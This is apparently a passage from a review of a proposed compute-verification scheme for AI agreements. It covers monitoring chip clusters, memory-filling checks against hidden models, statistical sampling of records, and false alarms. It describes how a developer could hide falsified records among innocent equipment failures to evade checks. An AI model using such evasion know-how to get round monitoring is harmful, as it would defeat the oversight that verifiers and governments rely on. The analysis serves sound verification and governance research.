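A monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips for text generation, since the important traffic consists of questions and answers. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data during each update. The verifier must either monitor the whole cluster as one group or tap some very fast internal links. Monitoring only what enters and leaves the cluster would capture the training data and the finished weights, but not the calculations in between.

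Cankaya suggests an optional memory check to make hidden computation harder. The verifier fills all of a machine's free memory with random data and then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. If the machine answers correctly and fast enough, it has no space left for an undeclared model. Filling the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours.

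The amount of recomputation needed depends on how rare a violation the verifier wants to find, not on the size of the data centre. If the verifier checks 3,000 random records and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. But some records may cover far more computation than others, so for compute accounting the verifier should sample records in proportion to their reported chip-hours. The 0.1% limit then applies to chip-hours. In the example, this would be 7,200 chip-hours, enough for about 10²² FLOP.

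The verifier could also use the information needed for recomputation to estimate utilisation instead of assuming it. Repeating a calculation exactly requires knowing the type of chip, the software, how the developer divided the model among the chips and how many requests were processed together. With these details, the verifier could simulate how busy the chips should have been and compare this with the work they finished. Cankaya describes this step only briefly, without a formula or a test.

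Cankaya wants the system mainly to provide evidence that identifies each piece of work, arguing that a model's total training computation is too coarse a measure to prevent secret AI development. That evidence would also help the verifier trace synthetic text from one monitored group into later training data.

### False alarms

Random checks deter a developer only if a failed check has consequences. Cankaya warns that innocent faults would soon make the agreement collapse if every mismatch counted as cheating. But if the two sides got used to dismissing mismatches as malfunctions, a developer could cheat and blame the equipment.

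A developer could hide falsified records among innocent failures without evading any checks. Suppose 1% of honest records fail for innocent reasons. A sample of 3,000 would then contain about 30 failures, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by five or more. A developer who falsified another 0.1% of its records would add only about three failures to the sample. To distinguish those extra failures clearly from chance, the verifier would need to check about 90,000 records, compared with 3,000 if there were no innocent failures.

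The objection is weaker for some checks than for others. A developer that can't produce the traffic behind a hash has failed outright, and Cankaya treats this differently from a recomputation that gives the wrong answer. If recomputation were exact, few mismatches would have innocent explanations. But Cankaya also wants AI models to judge whether the work was allowed, for example whether someone used an approved model for fraud. Such judgements will sometimes be wrong even if all the equipment works.

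The harm done by a false alarm also depends on the response to it. A false alarm would trigger an investigation if the FlexHEG device only produces receipts, but it might stop a training run if the device enforces rules. Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that would permanently disable a chip if they detected tampering, which is why their design requirements say false alarms must be rare.

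Cankaya proposes testing the equipment beforehand to learn how often it fails and why, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would eventually establish the cause. The draft doesn't give details of these investigations. For compute accounting, they could start with the number of chip-hours that the record accounts for. A failed check may not be worth pursuing over ten chip-hours, but a million would be good reason for the verifier to rerun more of the record.
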